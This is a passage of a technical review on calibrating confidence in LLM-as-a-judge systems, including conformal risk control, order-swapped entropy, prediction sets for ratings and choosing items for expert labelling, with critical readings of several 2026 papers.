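| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 54% | 79% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 44% | 88% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 58% | 76% |

Much of the extra coverage comes from more accurate verdicts rather than better selection of which ones to trust. A judge that is right on 88% of PopQA answers meets a 20% error target without abstaining. With stricter targets, selection matters more and coverage falls quickly. At a 10% target, the system accepted 87% of PopQA but only 4% of HotpotQA, and at 5% it accepted nothing on either.

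The paper attributes the gain to the evidence, and one of its controls supports that. When the judge checked its own first verdict without new evidence, coverage at the 20% target rose only from 59% to 60% on TriviaQA and from 5% to 7% on HotpotQA. But in another control, using the second prompt with the space for search results left empty raised coverage to 83% and 57%. On HotpotQA, then, a change of prompt produced most of the improvement without any evidence, perhaps because the empty space made the judge more likely to reject wrong answers.

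The paper also tests two trained measures of uncertainty that need the judge's hidden states. One is a small classifier, and the other comes from fine-tuning part of the judge to predict whether its verdict is right. At a 10% target on HotpotQA, coverage was 4% with entropy, 2% with the classifier and 44% with fine-tuning, so improving the uncertainty measure can matter as much as improving the judge. The paper reports no results for repeated sampling and leaves judges that don't expose their probabilities to future work, although sampling spread would be most useful for those judges.

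Its guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the exact bound holds for any one pair of thresholds, but the threshold search picks the best of up to a million pairs. Fixed-sequence testing needs an order in which to test the pairs, and with two thresholds there is no single natural one. Correcting for the search keeps the guarantee valid and barely reduces coverage on easy questions, but on hard ones it cuts coverage at the 20% error target from 82% to 5% for Natural Questions and from 74% to 30% for HotpotQA. The authors argue that this correction is far too strict, because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same items. Without it, the average error rate still stayed within the target for every combination of judge, dataset and answering model. It also did so on two datasets when they retrieved pages again three months later and got largely different ones.

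No human took part in the experiments. A language model produced the labels by comparing each answer with a reference, and the system left out the items it abstained on instead of passing them to a reviewer. We therefore don't know how many of those items a person would have judged correctly. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, a reviewer would have had to read 26% of the HotpotQA items at an error target of 20%, and 96% at a target of 10%.

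## Repeated votes against order-swapped probabilities: SCOPE

Most of the evidence on vote share so far comes from models that answer questions. *SCOPE* (Badshah et al., ICML 2026) tested it on judges that choose between two answers, with human preferences as the correct verdicts. The test is a small part of the paper, which otherwise covers a different signal, based on token probabilities from both orders of the two answers, and a rule for setting the threshold. Vote share did no better than chance, but some of the reported figures do not fit the set-up the paper describes, which weakens this evidence.

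### Asking in both orders

A judge that prefers whichever answer comes first can be very sure of a verdict that has nothing to do with quality. To expose this bias, Badshah and colleagues ask the judge twice, the second time with the answers swapped. Each time, the software reads the probability that the judge assigns to answer A, wherever A stands. It then averages the two:

p̄ = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

The verdict is A if p̄ is above one half and B if it is below. The uncertainty is the entropy of the average:

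u = −[p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)]

With natural logarithms, u runs from 0 to about 0.69. Three invented judges show how it behaves.

| Judge | Probability of A, shown first | Probability of A, shown second | Average | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A in both orders | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Prefers A mainly when it comes first | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Prefers the first position | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

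If the last judge gave five verdicts in one order, sampled at a temperature of 0.7, all five would agree 93% of the time. Swapping the order gives the same judge the highest possible uncertainty.

Taking the entropy does not change the ranking of items, so any improvement over ordinary token probability must come from the second order.

The main experiments used four open models as judges: Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. Each judged 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks: MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena and RewardBench, which tests reward models. Badshah and colleagues removed ties and told the judges to give only the letter of the better answer. The table shows AUROCs for Qwen2.5-14B.

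| Signal | Calls per pair | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 5 | 0.464 | 0.501 | 0.5 or less |
| Verbalized confidence | 1 | 0.450 | 0.502 | 0.476 |
| Majority share of five simulated annotators | 5 | 0.600 | 0.627 | 0.608 |
| Whether the verdicts in the two orders agree | 2 | 0.679 | 0.704 | 0.680 |
| Token probability, one order | 1 | 0.704 | 0.739 | 0.697 |
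| Order-swapped entropy | 2 | 0.777 | 0.809 | 0.744 |

Adding the second order raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07 for Qwen2.5-14B. The gains were smaller for the larger judges, at most 0.02 for Qwen2.5-32B and less than 0.01 for Llama. On Skywork-Critic, a small model trained specifically to compare answers, the second order lowered the AUROC on two of the three benchmarks. Position bias ranges from a large part of the problem to a negligible one, depending on the judge.

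Order-swapped entropy requires token probabilities, which many current judges do not expose. Checking whether the two verdicts agree requires only the verdicts themselves. This check had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.77 for all four judges on all three benchmarks, which is respectable for two calls. A developer who cannot get token probabilities could start with this check.

### Five votes at or below chance

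To test vote share, Badshah and colleagues drew five samples per pair at a temperature of 0.7 from the two smallest judges. Vote share's AUROC was 0.5 or less in five of the six combinations of judge and benchmark, and 0.501 in the sixth. The lowest was 0.413, for Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench, where a unanimous verdict was a slight sign that the judge was wrong. Order-swapped entropy had AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.81 on the same combinations.

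Badshah and colleagues point out that five votes on a two-way choice allow only three majority shares (0.6, 0.8 and 1.0), but this cannot fully explain why repeated votes did worse. The majority share of five simulated annotators also has three possible values, and its AUROC was 0.59 to 0.69. Agreement between the two orders has only two possible values and did better still.

Position bias does not explain the result either. Samples in a single order would repeat the bias, as the invented judge shows, but a single token probability has the same bias and still scored about 0.7 for Qwen2.5-14B. The judges' small size does not fully explain the result, since the same judges produced informative token probabilities. Larger judges might have more informative votes, but the experiment did not include any.

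The accuracy figures suggest that something else differed. Badshah and colleagues report that the majority of five votes was 7 to 10 points more accurate than the order-swapped verdict, except for Qwen2.5-14B on RewardBench, where the gain was 3.5 points. Gains of 7 to 10 points are almost impossible if the judge writes only a letter. The five votes are then draws from the same two probabilities, and their majority is nearly always the more probable letter, which the judge would have chosen anyway.

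A rough calculation suggests that majority voting should have changed accuracy very little. On MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-14B was right on 75.2% of pairs in a single order, with a calibration error of 23.4 points. If it was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was the sum of the two, about 98.6%. The majority of five samples would then differ from the more probable letter on at most 1.4% of pairs, so accuracy could rise by at most 1.4 points. But the reported majority accuracy was 83.7%, a rise of 8.5 points. Qwen2.5-7B reached 84.3% with five votes, while Llama, with ten times as many parameters, reached only 76.7% with both orders.

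The calibration figures are strange as well. A judge with 84.3% accuracy can be overconfident by at most 15.7 points on average, since vote share cannot exceed 100%. The reported calibration error was 24.1 points, so the judge must have been underconfident on some split votes. This is possible only if its majority verdict was right at least 84% of the time on three-to-two votes or at least 94% of the time on four-to-one votes. Such high accuracy would be surprising when the judge was nearly undecided.

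Perhaps the judges reasoned before voting, or voted on different pairs, or the scoring contained a mistake. Badshah and colleagues describe one judging prompt, from which they removed the request for an explanation, and they don't mention a separate set of pairs for the votes. If the judges reasoned before voting, the comparison changed both the signal and whether the judges reasoned. The two signals were also predicting different errors, because the majority verdicts were right on many pairs that the order-swapped verdicts got wrong.

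It is still believable that votes from small judges are nearly useless for ranking, since Jung and colleagues also got only a weak signal from 20 runs of Mistral-7B with reasoning. The finding that unanimity is a bad sign needs a replication that uses the same pairs and prompt and computes both signals from the same judge.

If the accuracy gain is real, it would also matter more to a developer than the AUROC. Five votes from Qwen2.5-7B would leave 15.7% errors on MT-Bench with no escalation. With order-swapped entropy and a 15% error target, the same judge had to leave 44% of the pairs without a verdict. Badshah and colleagues set accuracy aside because they were studying the confidence signal, but a system needs both. It could take its verdict from the votes and use order-swapped entropy to choose which pairs a human reads, a combination the paper did not test.

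### Verbalized confidence

Badshah and colleagues measured verbalized confidence by asking the judge to give a number from 0 (a total guess) to 1 (absolute certainty) along with its verdict. For the three larger judges, the AUROC of this confidence was between 0.45 and 0.50 on the main benchmarks. It was slightly higher on a set of safety comparisons, at 0.55 and 0.58 for the two small judges. These results may be so much worse than those of DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on general knowledge because these judges were not reasoning models and were rating a preference rather than recalling a fact.

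Verbalized confidence nevertheless had a lower calibration error than order-swapped entropy for Llama on all three benchmarks (0.096 against 0.145 on MT-Bench, for example). But good calibration alone does not make a signal useful for choosing what to escalate.

On Skywork-Critic, the AUROC of verbalized confidence was exactly 0.500 on every benchmark. Badshah and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the model was trained to produce only a verdict. The calibration errors suggest a more specific cause. They were 0.271, 0.384 and 0.259, which almost exactly match the model's accuracy minus one half (0.271, 0.385 and 0.259). One would expect this if every pair had received a confidence of 0.5, perhaps because the software filled in a default when it found no number. The model may therefore have stated no confidence at all, rather than a misleading one.

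### A budget for errors

SCOPE's calibration rule works with any of these signals. With an error target of α, each accepted calibration item with a right verdict counts as −α and each with a wrong verdict counts as 1 − α. A threshold passes if the total is −1 or less, which is the same as

errors ≤ α × accepted items − 1

At a 10% target, 100 accepted items may contain at most nine errors. The 91 right verdicts contribute −9.1 and the nine wrong ones 8.1, for a total of −1. A tenth error would raise the total to 0, and the threshold would fail. The margin of 1 leaves room for the next, unlabelled item, which can add at most 0.9.

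The exact binomial bound in *Trust or Escalate* is stricter. The table compares the two rules at a 10% error target, with a 10% chance of failure allowed for the binomial bound.

| Accepted calibration items | Errors allowed by SCOPE | Errors allowed by the binomial bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Cannot pass |
| 22 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 9 | 5 |
| 200 | 19 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 87 |

SCOPE also uses the most lenient threshold that passes, even if stricter ones fail. In the invented example for *Trust or Escalate*, where the search stopped at 200 accepted items, SCOPE would accept all 400.

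SCOPE's extra coverage comes with a weaker guarantee. The binomial bound limits the chance that a developer's own threshold has too high an error rate, while SCOPE limits only the average error rate over all possible calibration sets. With Skywork-Critic on MT-Bench, the error rate among accepted verdicts averaged 9.8% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the error rates roughly follow a bell curve, nearly half the splits exceeded the 10% target and about one in six exceeded 12%. Some of that variation comes from the limited number of test items. But thresholds set without any margin missed the target about as often in the experiments by Jung and colleagues, and SCOPE's margin of one error is hardly different from none when hundreds of items are accepted.

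An average may be enough for a developer who calibrates many judges and cares about the overall error rate, but the stricter bound is more useful to one who calibrates a single judge and then relies on it for months. The same three researchers switched to the binomial bound in their next paper, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*.

### A gap in the proof

Even the average guarantee does not hold in every case that Badshah and colleagues claim. If a judge is wrong on 15% of items and its confidence is unrelated to its errors, 15% of the accepted verdicts will be wrong at any threshold, so a valid rule with a 10% target would have to accept nothing. But SCOPE passes a threshold that accepts the ten most confident calibration items if all ten are right, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. SCOPE therefore accepts verdicts after roughly a fifth or more of calibration draws, and the error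 rate of those verdicts is always 15%.

The proof wrongly treats the new item as interchangeable with the calibration items after the threshold has been set. The threshold was chosen to give good results on the calibration items, without using the new item. This difference does no harm when loosening a threshold can only move the loss in one direction, but here the loss can rise or fall because each newly accepted verdict may be right or wrong.

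Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, analyses an almost identical rule and shows that its guarantee needs an extra term:

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × K / (n + 1)

n is the number of calibration items. Removing one item can move the threshold some number of places in the ranking, and K is the largest such move, averaged over calibration sets. With a 10% target, 1,000 calibration items and a K of 5, the term is about 0.009. The term stays small when confidence ranks items well, because the error rate then crosses the target at one clear point. With a poor ranking, the error rate may stay near the target over a long stretch of the ranking, so removing one item can move the threshold many places.

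A larger calibration set also helps. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show that when the developer chooses among m fixed thresholds using n calibration labels, the excess over the target is on the order of √(log m / n), so quadrupling the number of labels roughly halves it.

In SCOPE's main experiments, the average error rate stayed between 9.7% and 9.9% against a 10% target, so the gap caused no visible harm there. The gap matters most for judges whose confidence carries little information, which are also the judges for which a developer would most want a guarantee.

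### How many verdicts the system accepts

The table gives coverage at a 10% error target. On MT-Bench, Badshah and colleagues also ran their own version of *Trust or Escalate*.

| Judge | *Trust or Escalate*, MT-Bench | SCOPE, MT-Bench | SCOPE, Chatbot Arena | SCOPE, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.6% | 24.6% | 43.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20.0% | 50.4% | 46.6% | 89.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20.1% | 50.2% | 55.1% | 98.3% |
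| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.1% | 54.3% | 58.3% | 93.5% |

SCOPE accepted up to three times as many verdicts as *Trust or Escalate*, but the comparison is uneven. The version of *Trust or Escalate* in this comparison measured confidence by the majority share of five simulated annotators, whereas Jung and colleagues averaged the annotators' probabilities. The majority share has only three possible values, so the search could accept the unanimous items and little else. *Trust or Escalate* also had to meet a stricter guarantee than SCOPE. Giving both rules the same order-swapped entropy would show how much the stricter guarantee reduces coverage, but Badshah and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

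SCOPE accepted few judgments on harder material. On JudgeBench, whose pairs cover subjects such as maths and coding, Qwen2.5-7B was right on only 58% of pairs and Qwen2.5-14B on 60%. At a 10% target, coverage was 2.3% for the 7B model and 11.4% for the 14B model, leaving a human to read about 98 or 89 of every 100 pairs. On the safety comparisons, coverage was 14% and 20%.

The low average error rates on JudgeBench, 5% and 6%, are weak evidence that the accepted verdicts were reliable. Runs that accept no verdicts appear to count as having no errors, which pulls the average down.

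Better judges raise coverage more than a better threshold rule could. GPT-6 Astra, the second judge in the cascade that starts with Jev, was right on 93% of JudgeBench pairs and would meet a 10% error target there without abstaining. Similarly, Skywork-Critic kept 99.6% coverage on RewardBench because it was already right on 90% of pairs there.

### Few labels and wrong labels

Coverage levelled off at a few hundred calibration labels. For Llama on MT-Bench, it was 36% with 50 labels, 50% with 200 and 55% with 1,000. The average error rate stayed at or below the target at every size. With 50 labels, though, the rule often cannot accept anything, because it requires at least ten accepted items without an error.

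Human labels contain errors, so Badshah and colleagues randomly flipped some of the calibration labels and left the test labels unchanged. The results for Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, again at a 10% target, are typical.

| Calibration labels flipped | Coverage | Error rate on test items |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.6% | 9.8% |
| 5% | 46.7% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 13.7% | 0.3% |
| 15% | 0% | 0% |

Random labeling mistakes make the judge look worse than it is. If e is its true error rate and 5% of labels are flipped, the apparent rate is 0.95e + 0.05(1 − e), or 0.05 + 0.9e. That reaches 10% when e is 5.6%, close to the 5.3% in the table. If 10% of labels are flipped, even a perfect judge appears to be wrong 10% of the time, and the system can accept judgments only when the calibration set happens to show a lower error rate.

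Randomly flipping labels reduces coverage but not safety. Labels that share the judge's mistakes would reduce safety and increase coverage. If hurried annotators and the judge both favour longer answers, calibration will count some of the judge's errors as correct verdicts, and the threshold will be too lenient. The experiment used only random flips, so it didn't test how SCOPE behaves with biased labels.

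### A threshold from easier material

The clearest failure came when Badshah and colleagues set the threshold on one benchmark and used it on another. The table shows the range across the four main judges for a 10% target.

| Threshold set on | Used on | Error rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | MT-Bench | 15.7–19.3% | 60–98% |
| RewardBench | Chatbot Arena | 14.9–20.3% | 63–98% |
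| Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench | 9.9–12.2% | 40–56% |
| MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena | 7.9–9.9% | 29–58% |
| Chatbot Arena | RewardBench | 3.8–6.7% | 44–71% |
| MT-Bench | RewardBench | 3.5–5.3% | 35–67% |

RewardBench is the easiest of the three. Qwen2.5-32B was right on 89% of RewardBench pairs, so a threshold that accepted 98% of them met the target. On Chatbot Arena, the same threshold also accepted 98% of pairs, but the judge was right on only 79%, and the error rate among accepted verdicts was twice the target. The judge's confidence did not fall enough on the harder pairs for the threshold to reject more of them.

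A threshold set on harder material is conservative and sends humans more items than necessary. With the MT-Bench threshold, Qwen2.5-32B accepted 67% of RewardBench pairs instead of 98%. Badshah and colleagues describe transfer between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as successful, but three of the four judges exceeded the target when the threshold came from Chatbot Arena, one of them by more than two points.

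Switching to new chatbots did less harm in the test by Jung and colleagues, as did switching to new search results in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, but in each test the source of the questions did not change. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* still recommends recalibrating after any change to the task, the judge or the model whose answers the judge assesses.

Coverage alone would not have revealed the failure, because it hardly changed between RewardBench and the harder benchmarks. A developer therefore has to check some accepted verdicts as well as the escalated ones. For example, a human could label 100 accepted verdicts from the new material, and the developer could recalibrate if 16 or more are wrong. A true error rate of 20% would then trigger recalibration 87% of the time, and a rate of 10% would trigger it only 4% of the time.

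## Conformal prediction sets for judges that give ratings

The guarantees in *Trust or Escalate* and SCOPE limit how often accepted pairwise verdicts are wrong. Ratings need a different kind of guarantee, because a judge that gives a 3 where a human gives a 4 is less wrong than one that gives a 1. Conformal prediction turns each rating into a set of plausible human ratings, such as 3 to 5. A system could then escalate the items with wide sets. But in the main test of this idea, set width separated hard criteria from easy ones much better than it did hard items from easy ones.

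### From a rating to a set

In split conformal prediction, a nonconformity score measures how far apart the judge's and the human's ratings are on each calibration item. The simplest is the absolute difference:

s = |judge's rating − human rating|

The developer chooses α, the share of misses to allow, and sorts the n calibration scores from smallest to largest. The threshold q is the score in position

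⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new item, the set contains every rating within q of the judge's rating.

Suppose there are 19 calibration items and α is 10%, so q is the 18th smallest score (0.9 × 20 = 18). The judge matched the humans on eight items and was off by 1 point on seven items, 2 points on three items and 3 points on one item. The 18th smallest score is therefore 2, so q is 2. If the judge gives a new item a 4, the set is {2, 3, 4, 5}.

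If the new item is exchangeable with the calibration items, the set is guaranteed to contain the human rating at least 90% of the time. This is because the new item's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than q. Statisticians use "coverage" for the rate at which sets contain the human rating. We call it "set coverage" here because "coverage" elsewhere means the share of verdicts that a system accepts.

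This formula uses the same threshold for every item. The number of ratings in the set therefore depends only on the judge's rating and on where the scale ends:

| Threshold q | Judge gives 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

### Set width and error in 1,918 ratings

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, used this formula to test whether the width of a prediction set works as a warning sign. They took 240 summaries from SummEval, a public collection of machine-written news summaries. Three people had rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Four judges (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral Small 3.1) rated every summary once per criterion, giving a single digit with no explanation. Gupta and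 Kumar used half of the summaries to set a threshold for each judge and criterion, and the other half to test it.

The width therefore comes from the rating itself, not from repeated samples or token probabilities. The judges did compare pairs of summaries three times each, but those answers were used to look for cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

The prediction sets met the 90% coverage target for every judge and criterion. Across 1,918 pooled ratings, set width had a rank correlation of 0.576 with the gap between judge and human ratings. The correlations within each criterion were much lower.

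| Criterion | Average set size, by judge | Width–error correlation, judges pooled | Width–error correlation, single judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2.8–3.2 | −0.01 | – |
| Coherence | 3.0–4.5 | 0.16 | −0.03 to 0.18 |
| Consistency | 4.5–5.0 | 0.34 | 0.08 to 0.65 |
| Fluency | 4.8–5.0 | 0.15 | – |

The four pooled correlations average 0.16, so most of the 0.576 comes from differences between criteria. In an invented example, a judge is off by 0 or 1 equally often on relevance, where every set has three ratings, and by 1 or 2 equally often on fluency, where every set has five. Width is constant within each criterion, so it cannot rank the items there, but its correlation with error across both criteria is 0.71. Since the threshold is calculated from past errors, a high pooled correlation mostly shows that a criterion with large errors in one half of the data also has large errors in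 the other.

Even the correlations for a single criterion combine four judges with different thresholds. For one judge and one criterion, width can only reflect whether the rating was near the middle or the end of the scale. Qwen's 0.65 on consistency is the only strong correlation reported for a single judge. Its average set size of 4.48 suggests that the threshold was 3 and that Qwen gave about half of the summaries a 1 or a 5. If most of those were 5s that the humans agreed with, using the width amounts to trusting Qwen's 5s. That could be useful, but a developer could find the same rule by checking Qwen's error rate for each rating.

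Gupta and Kumar also found that judges tend to give wide sets to the same summaries. The average correlation between two judges' widths was 0.38 for fluency, 0.36 for relevance, 0.32 for consistency and 0.10 for coherence. They conclude that width reflects the difficulty of the document. But two judges will also agree on width if they agree on which summaries get 5s and which get 4s, whether or not the 4s are harder to judge.

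The highest correlation, 0.81 between GPT-4o mini and Mistral on fluency, probably depends on very few summaries. Both judges had an average set size of 4.99, so nearly every set contained the whole scale. The correlation would be 0.81 if one judge had a smaller set for three of the 240 summaries and the other judge had a smaller set for two of those three.

The study's suggested escalation rule is to accept a rating when its prediction set has at most two members and to consider asking a human when the set has all five. For fluency, the average set sizes imply that humans would read roughly 76 to 99% of the summaries, depending on the judge. For relevance, the rule would accept about 18% of Llama's ratings (the 1s and 5s) but would not cover the rest, whose sets have three members.

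### Shorter intervals for the same summaries

Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about fluency and consistency. They used all 1,600 SummEval summaries and three judges, two of which Gupta and Kumar also tested. The judge reasoned before giving its rating, and the signal was the log-probabilities of the digits 1 to 5 at the point where the rating appeared, taken from a single run.

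They compared nine conformal methods over 30 random splits of the data, calibrating each method on one half and testing it on the other. Their preferred method, R2CCP, trains a small neural network to predict the distribution of human scores from the five log-probabilities and keeps the most probable range. The human score was the average of three raters' scores, so it could fall between whole numbers. The table shows average interval lengths in points, on a scale from 1 to 5 that is 4 points long. After they rounded the ends of R2CCP's intervals to possible scores, the intervals contained the human score 91 to 94% of the time.

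| Criterion | GPT-4o mini, rating ± threshold | GPT-4o mini, R2CCP | Qwen2.5-72B, rating ± threshold | Qwen2.5-72B, R2CCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2.17 | 1.97 | 1.99 | 1.98 |
| Coherence | 3.51 | 2.62 | 2.62 | 2.43 |
| Consistency | 3.76 | 0.68 | 3.48 | 0.59 |
| Fluency | 3.99 | 0.91 | 3.76 | 0.95 |

The two methods roughly agree on relevance, but on fluency one interval covers almost the whole scale and the other less than a quarter of it. This is probably because the judges were consistently too strict. In Sheng and colleagues' experiments, the raw fluency ratings from both judges were off by about two points on average, while the midpoints of the R2CCP intervals were off by about half a point. If a judge gives a 3 to every summary that humans give a 5, the simple formula sets q at 2 and returns the entire scale. A method that learns from the calibration set to add two points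 would return just {5}. Gupta and Kumar's advice to distrust any model's fluency ratings therefore comes partly from their formula.

Nearly all SummEval summaries are fluent, so a short interval near the top of the scale would usually contain the human score whatever rating the judge gave. The short intervals therefore don't show that the judges assess fluency well. For Qwen, the rank correlation between judge and human was 0.31 for the raw ratings and 0.34 for the interval midpoints. The correction made the scores much more accurate but hardly improved their order, which escalation depends on.

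The same weakness appeared when Sheng and colleagues calibrated on the news summaries and tested on summaries of dialogues. The consistency intervals were still only about 0.6 points long, but they contained the human score just 18 to 24% of the time. The intervals had been short because of the news summaries, not because the judges could recognize errors.

On four sets of reasoning problems with about 200 items each, R2CCP's set coverage was only 84 to 88% before rounding. The paper suggests that the calibration sets were too small. A small calibration set makes coverage vary more between splits, but the guarantee on average coverage holds for any calibration set size, so the low coverage probably has another cause. The same labelled items may have been used both to train the network and to set the threshold, which would make the errors look smaller than they will be on new items.

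Sheng and colleagues also calculated how well one human rater predicts the average of all three. The human's interval for coherence was 2.0 points long, compared with 2.2 to 2.7 for the judges, and its coverage was higher. The comparison favours the human because their own rating is part of the average. Even so, a developer who escalates a coherence rating to one person should expect a rating only somewhat more precise than the judge's.

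### Combining conformal prediction with sampling spread

Conformal prediction can turn sampling spread into an estimate of how far a rating may be from a human's. One way is to divide each calibration error by the judge's spread on that item:

s = |average rating − human rating| / (spread + c)

The constant c prevents division by zero. The interval for a new item is its average rating plus or minus q × (spread + c), so items with more spread get wider intervals. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar rescaling for the factual accuracy of long texts, though not with a judge's sampling spread.

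Suppose c is 0.5 and calibration gives a q of 1.5. An item with a spread of 0.1 gets an interval of ±0.9, and one with a spread of 1.1 gets ±2.4. If the judge gives the same rating on every run but is three points too high, the spread is zero and the interval is only ±0.75, so it misses the human rating. The guarantee allows up to 10% of items to be missed in this way. If such errors were more common in the calibration set, q would rise, which would widen every interval enough to keep the guarantee, but the items with these errors would still have the shortest intervals.

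Conformal prediction therefore cannot make an uninformative signal useful for ranking items. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case with judges that rate answers about images. Two of the paper's conformal methods gave every answer the interval from 1 to 5 after rounding, which guarantees 100% coverage but does not help decide which answers to send to a human. Better signals and cleaner labels made the intervals much narrower. With R2CCP, one judge's intervals averaged 3.05 points on a mixture of 14 visual tasks, where its correlation with a single human rater was 0.40. On image captions rated by several people, the same judge's intervals averaged 0.68 points and the correlation was 0.91.

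Where token probabilities are available, they may make some repeated runs unnecessary. In one example from Sheng and colleagues, GPT-4o mini rated the same summary 5 on one run and 4 on another. The probabilities of a 4 and a 5 were about 35% and 64% on the first run, and 58% and 40% on the second. The two intervals were almost identical, 4.61 to 5 and 4.63 to 5, because nearly all the probability in both runs was split between the top two ratings. None of these studies calibrated intervals on the spread of repeated ratings, so it is unknown whether spread would give shorter intervals than a single run's probabilities.

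### Average coverage and coverage for each item

A set coverage of 90% is an average over items. Suppose humans rate 92% of summaries 4 or 5, and a system returns {4, 5} every time. Its set coverage is 92%, above the 90% target, but its sets never contain the human rating of a bad summary. A user who takes {4, 5} to mean that a given summary has a 90% chance of being good will be misled about every bad one.

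Ideally, the guarantee would hold for each item given everything the system knows about it. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains why no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. The intervals would have to be infinitely long on average or, on a bounded scale, too wide to be informative. A developer rarely has several labelled items exactly like the new one, so they usually cannot check the miss rate for that item alone.

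A developer can get guarantees for groups of items by calibrating each group separately. Kumar and colleagues did this for easy, medium and hard visual tasks. The average interval for easy tasks shrank from 3.55 to 2.96 points, while set coverage on hard tasks rose from 96.7% to 98.2% with slightly longer intervals. Each group must be large enough to calibrate, and the developer must know which group a new item belongs to.

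Escalation usually matters most for bad answers, which the developer cannot identify in advance. The main judge in the same study rated the worst answers 1.73 points too high on average, and set coverage for those answers fell to 88.9%. That is only slightly below 90%, but the intervals typically spanned most of the scale, and shorter ones would have missed more of the bad answers.

A developer can still protect this group by using a separate threshold for each possible human rating. To decide whether 1 belongs in the set, the system compares the new item only with calibration items that humans rated 1. At a 90% target, this requires at least nine such items. If the judge often gives bad answers a 4, 1 stays in the set whenever the judge gives a 4. These sets may be too wide to save much human work, but they show that the judge often fails to recognize bad answers.

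## Choosing which items experts should label

In September 2026, Lail proposed splitting a judge's uncertainty so that experts label the items where it comes from missing knowledge, rather than items they would keep disagreeing about. On real data, ranking items by this part of the uncertainty removed almost twice as much error as ranking them by total uncertainty, but choosing the items with the fewest labels worked about as well. Both rules choose labels to correct individual items. Estimating an average, such as the share of good answers, requires a quite different distribution of labels.

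### Counting a prediction as labels

Lail's judge predicts how a pool of experts would split, for example 60% for answer A, 30% for B and 10% for C. A regression fitted to existing expert labels estimates how many expert labels this prediction should count as. This number is called trust, or λ. A prediction with a trust of five counts as much as five expert labels.

The belief about the pool's true split is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about shares that add up to one. It has one number for each possible answer:

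αⱼ = λqⱼ + cⱼ

Here qⱼ is the share the judge predicts for answer j, and cⱼ is the number of experts who have chosen it so far. The sum of these numbers is the total evidence, α₀, and dividing each one by α₀ gives the updated prediction. In this example the trust is five, and five experts have labelled the item.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's prediction | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1 |
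| Prediction as labels (× 5) | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Expert labels | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Sum (α) | 4 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| New prediction | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1 |

The favourite changes from A to B. If the trust were 50, the same five labels would leave A ahead, with 56% against 35%.

The entropy of the new prediction is again the sum of expected disagreement and ignorance. The first part has an exact formula:

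expected disagreement = ψ(α₀ + 1) − Σ mⱼψ(αⱼ + 1)

mⱼ is the new prediction for answer j, and ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. Subtracting the expected disagreement from the entropy leaves the ignorance. With natural logarithms, the total before the five labels was 0.898, made up of 0.738 disagreement and 0.160 ignorance. Afterwards it was 0.845, made up of 0.761 and 0.084. The labels halved the ignorance, but the total fell by only 6%, because most of it was expected disagreement.

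Entropy depends only on the predicted split, not on how much evidence supports it. The table shows three invented items, each with two possible answers and a trust of five.

| Judge's prediction | Expert labels so far | Total entropy | Expected disagreement | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | None | 0.693 | 0.603 | 0.090 |
| 50–50 | 10 for each answer | 0.693 | 0.674 | 0.020 |
| 70–30 | None | 0.611 | 0.523 | 0.088 |

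The first two items have the same entropy, but twenty experts have already labeled the second and shown that experts really do disagree about it. Ranking by total entropy would even send the second item to an expert before the third, although much less is known about the third. Lail also derives the expected drop in squared error from one more label, which is (1 − Σmⱼ²) / (α₀ + 1)². This drop is about 16 times as large for the third item as for the second.

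None of these formulas uses sampling spread. The closest measure is the spread of the judge's predictions across three paraphrases of the prompt, which is only one input to the regression that sets the trust. The other inputs are the judge's verbalized confidence, the number of labels an item already has, and how closely the item resembles labelled ones. The regression learns from the labels how much weight to give each input, so it can ignore the spread if it doesn't predict error.

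### Dice with a known bias

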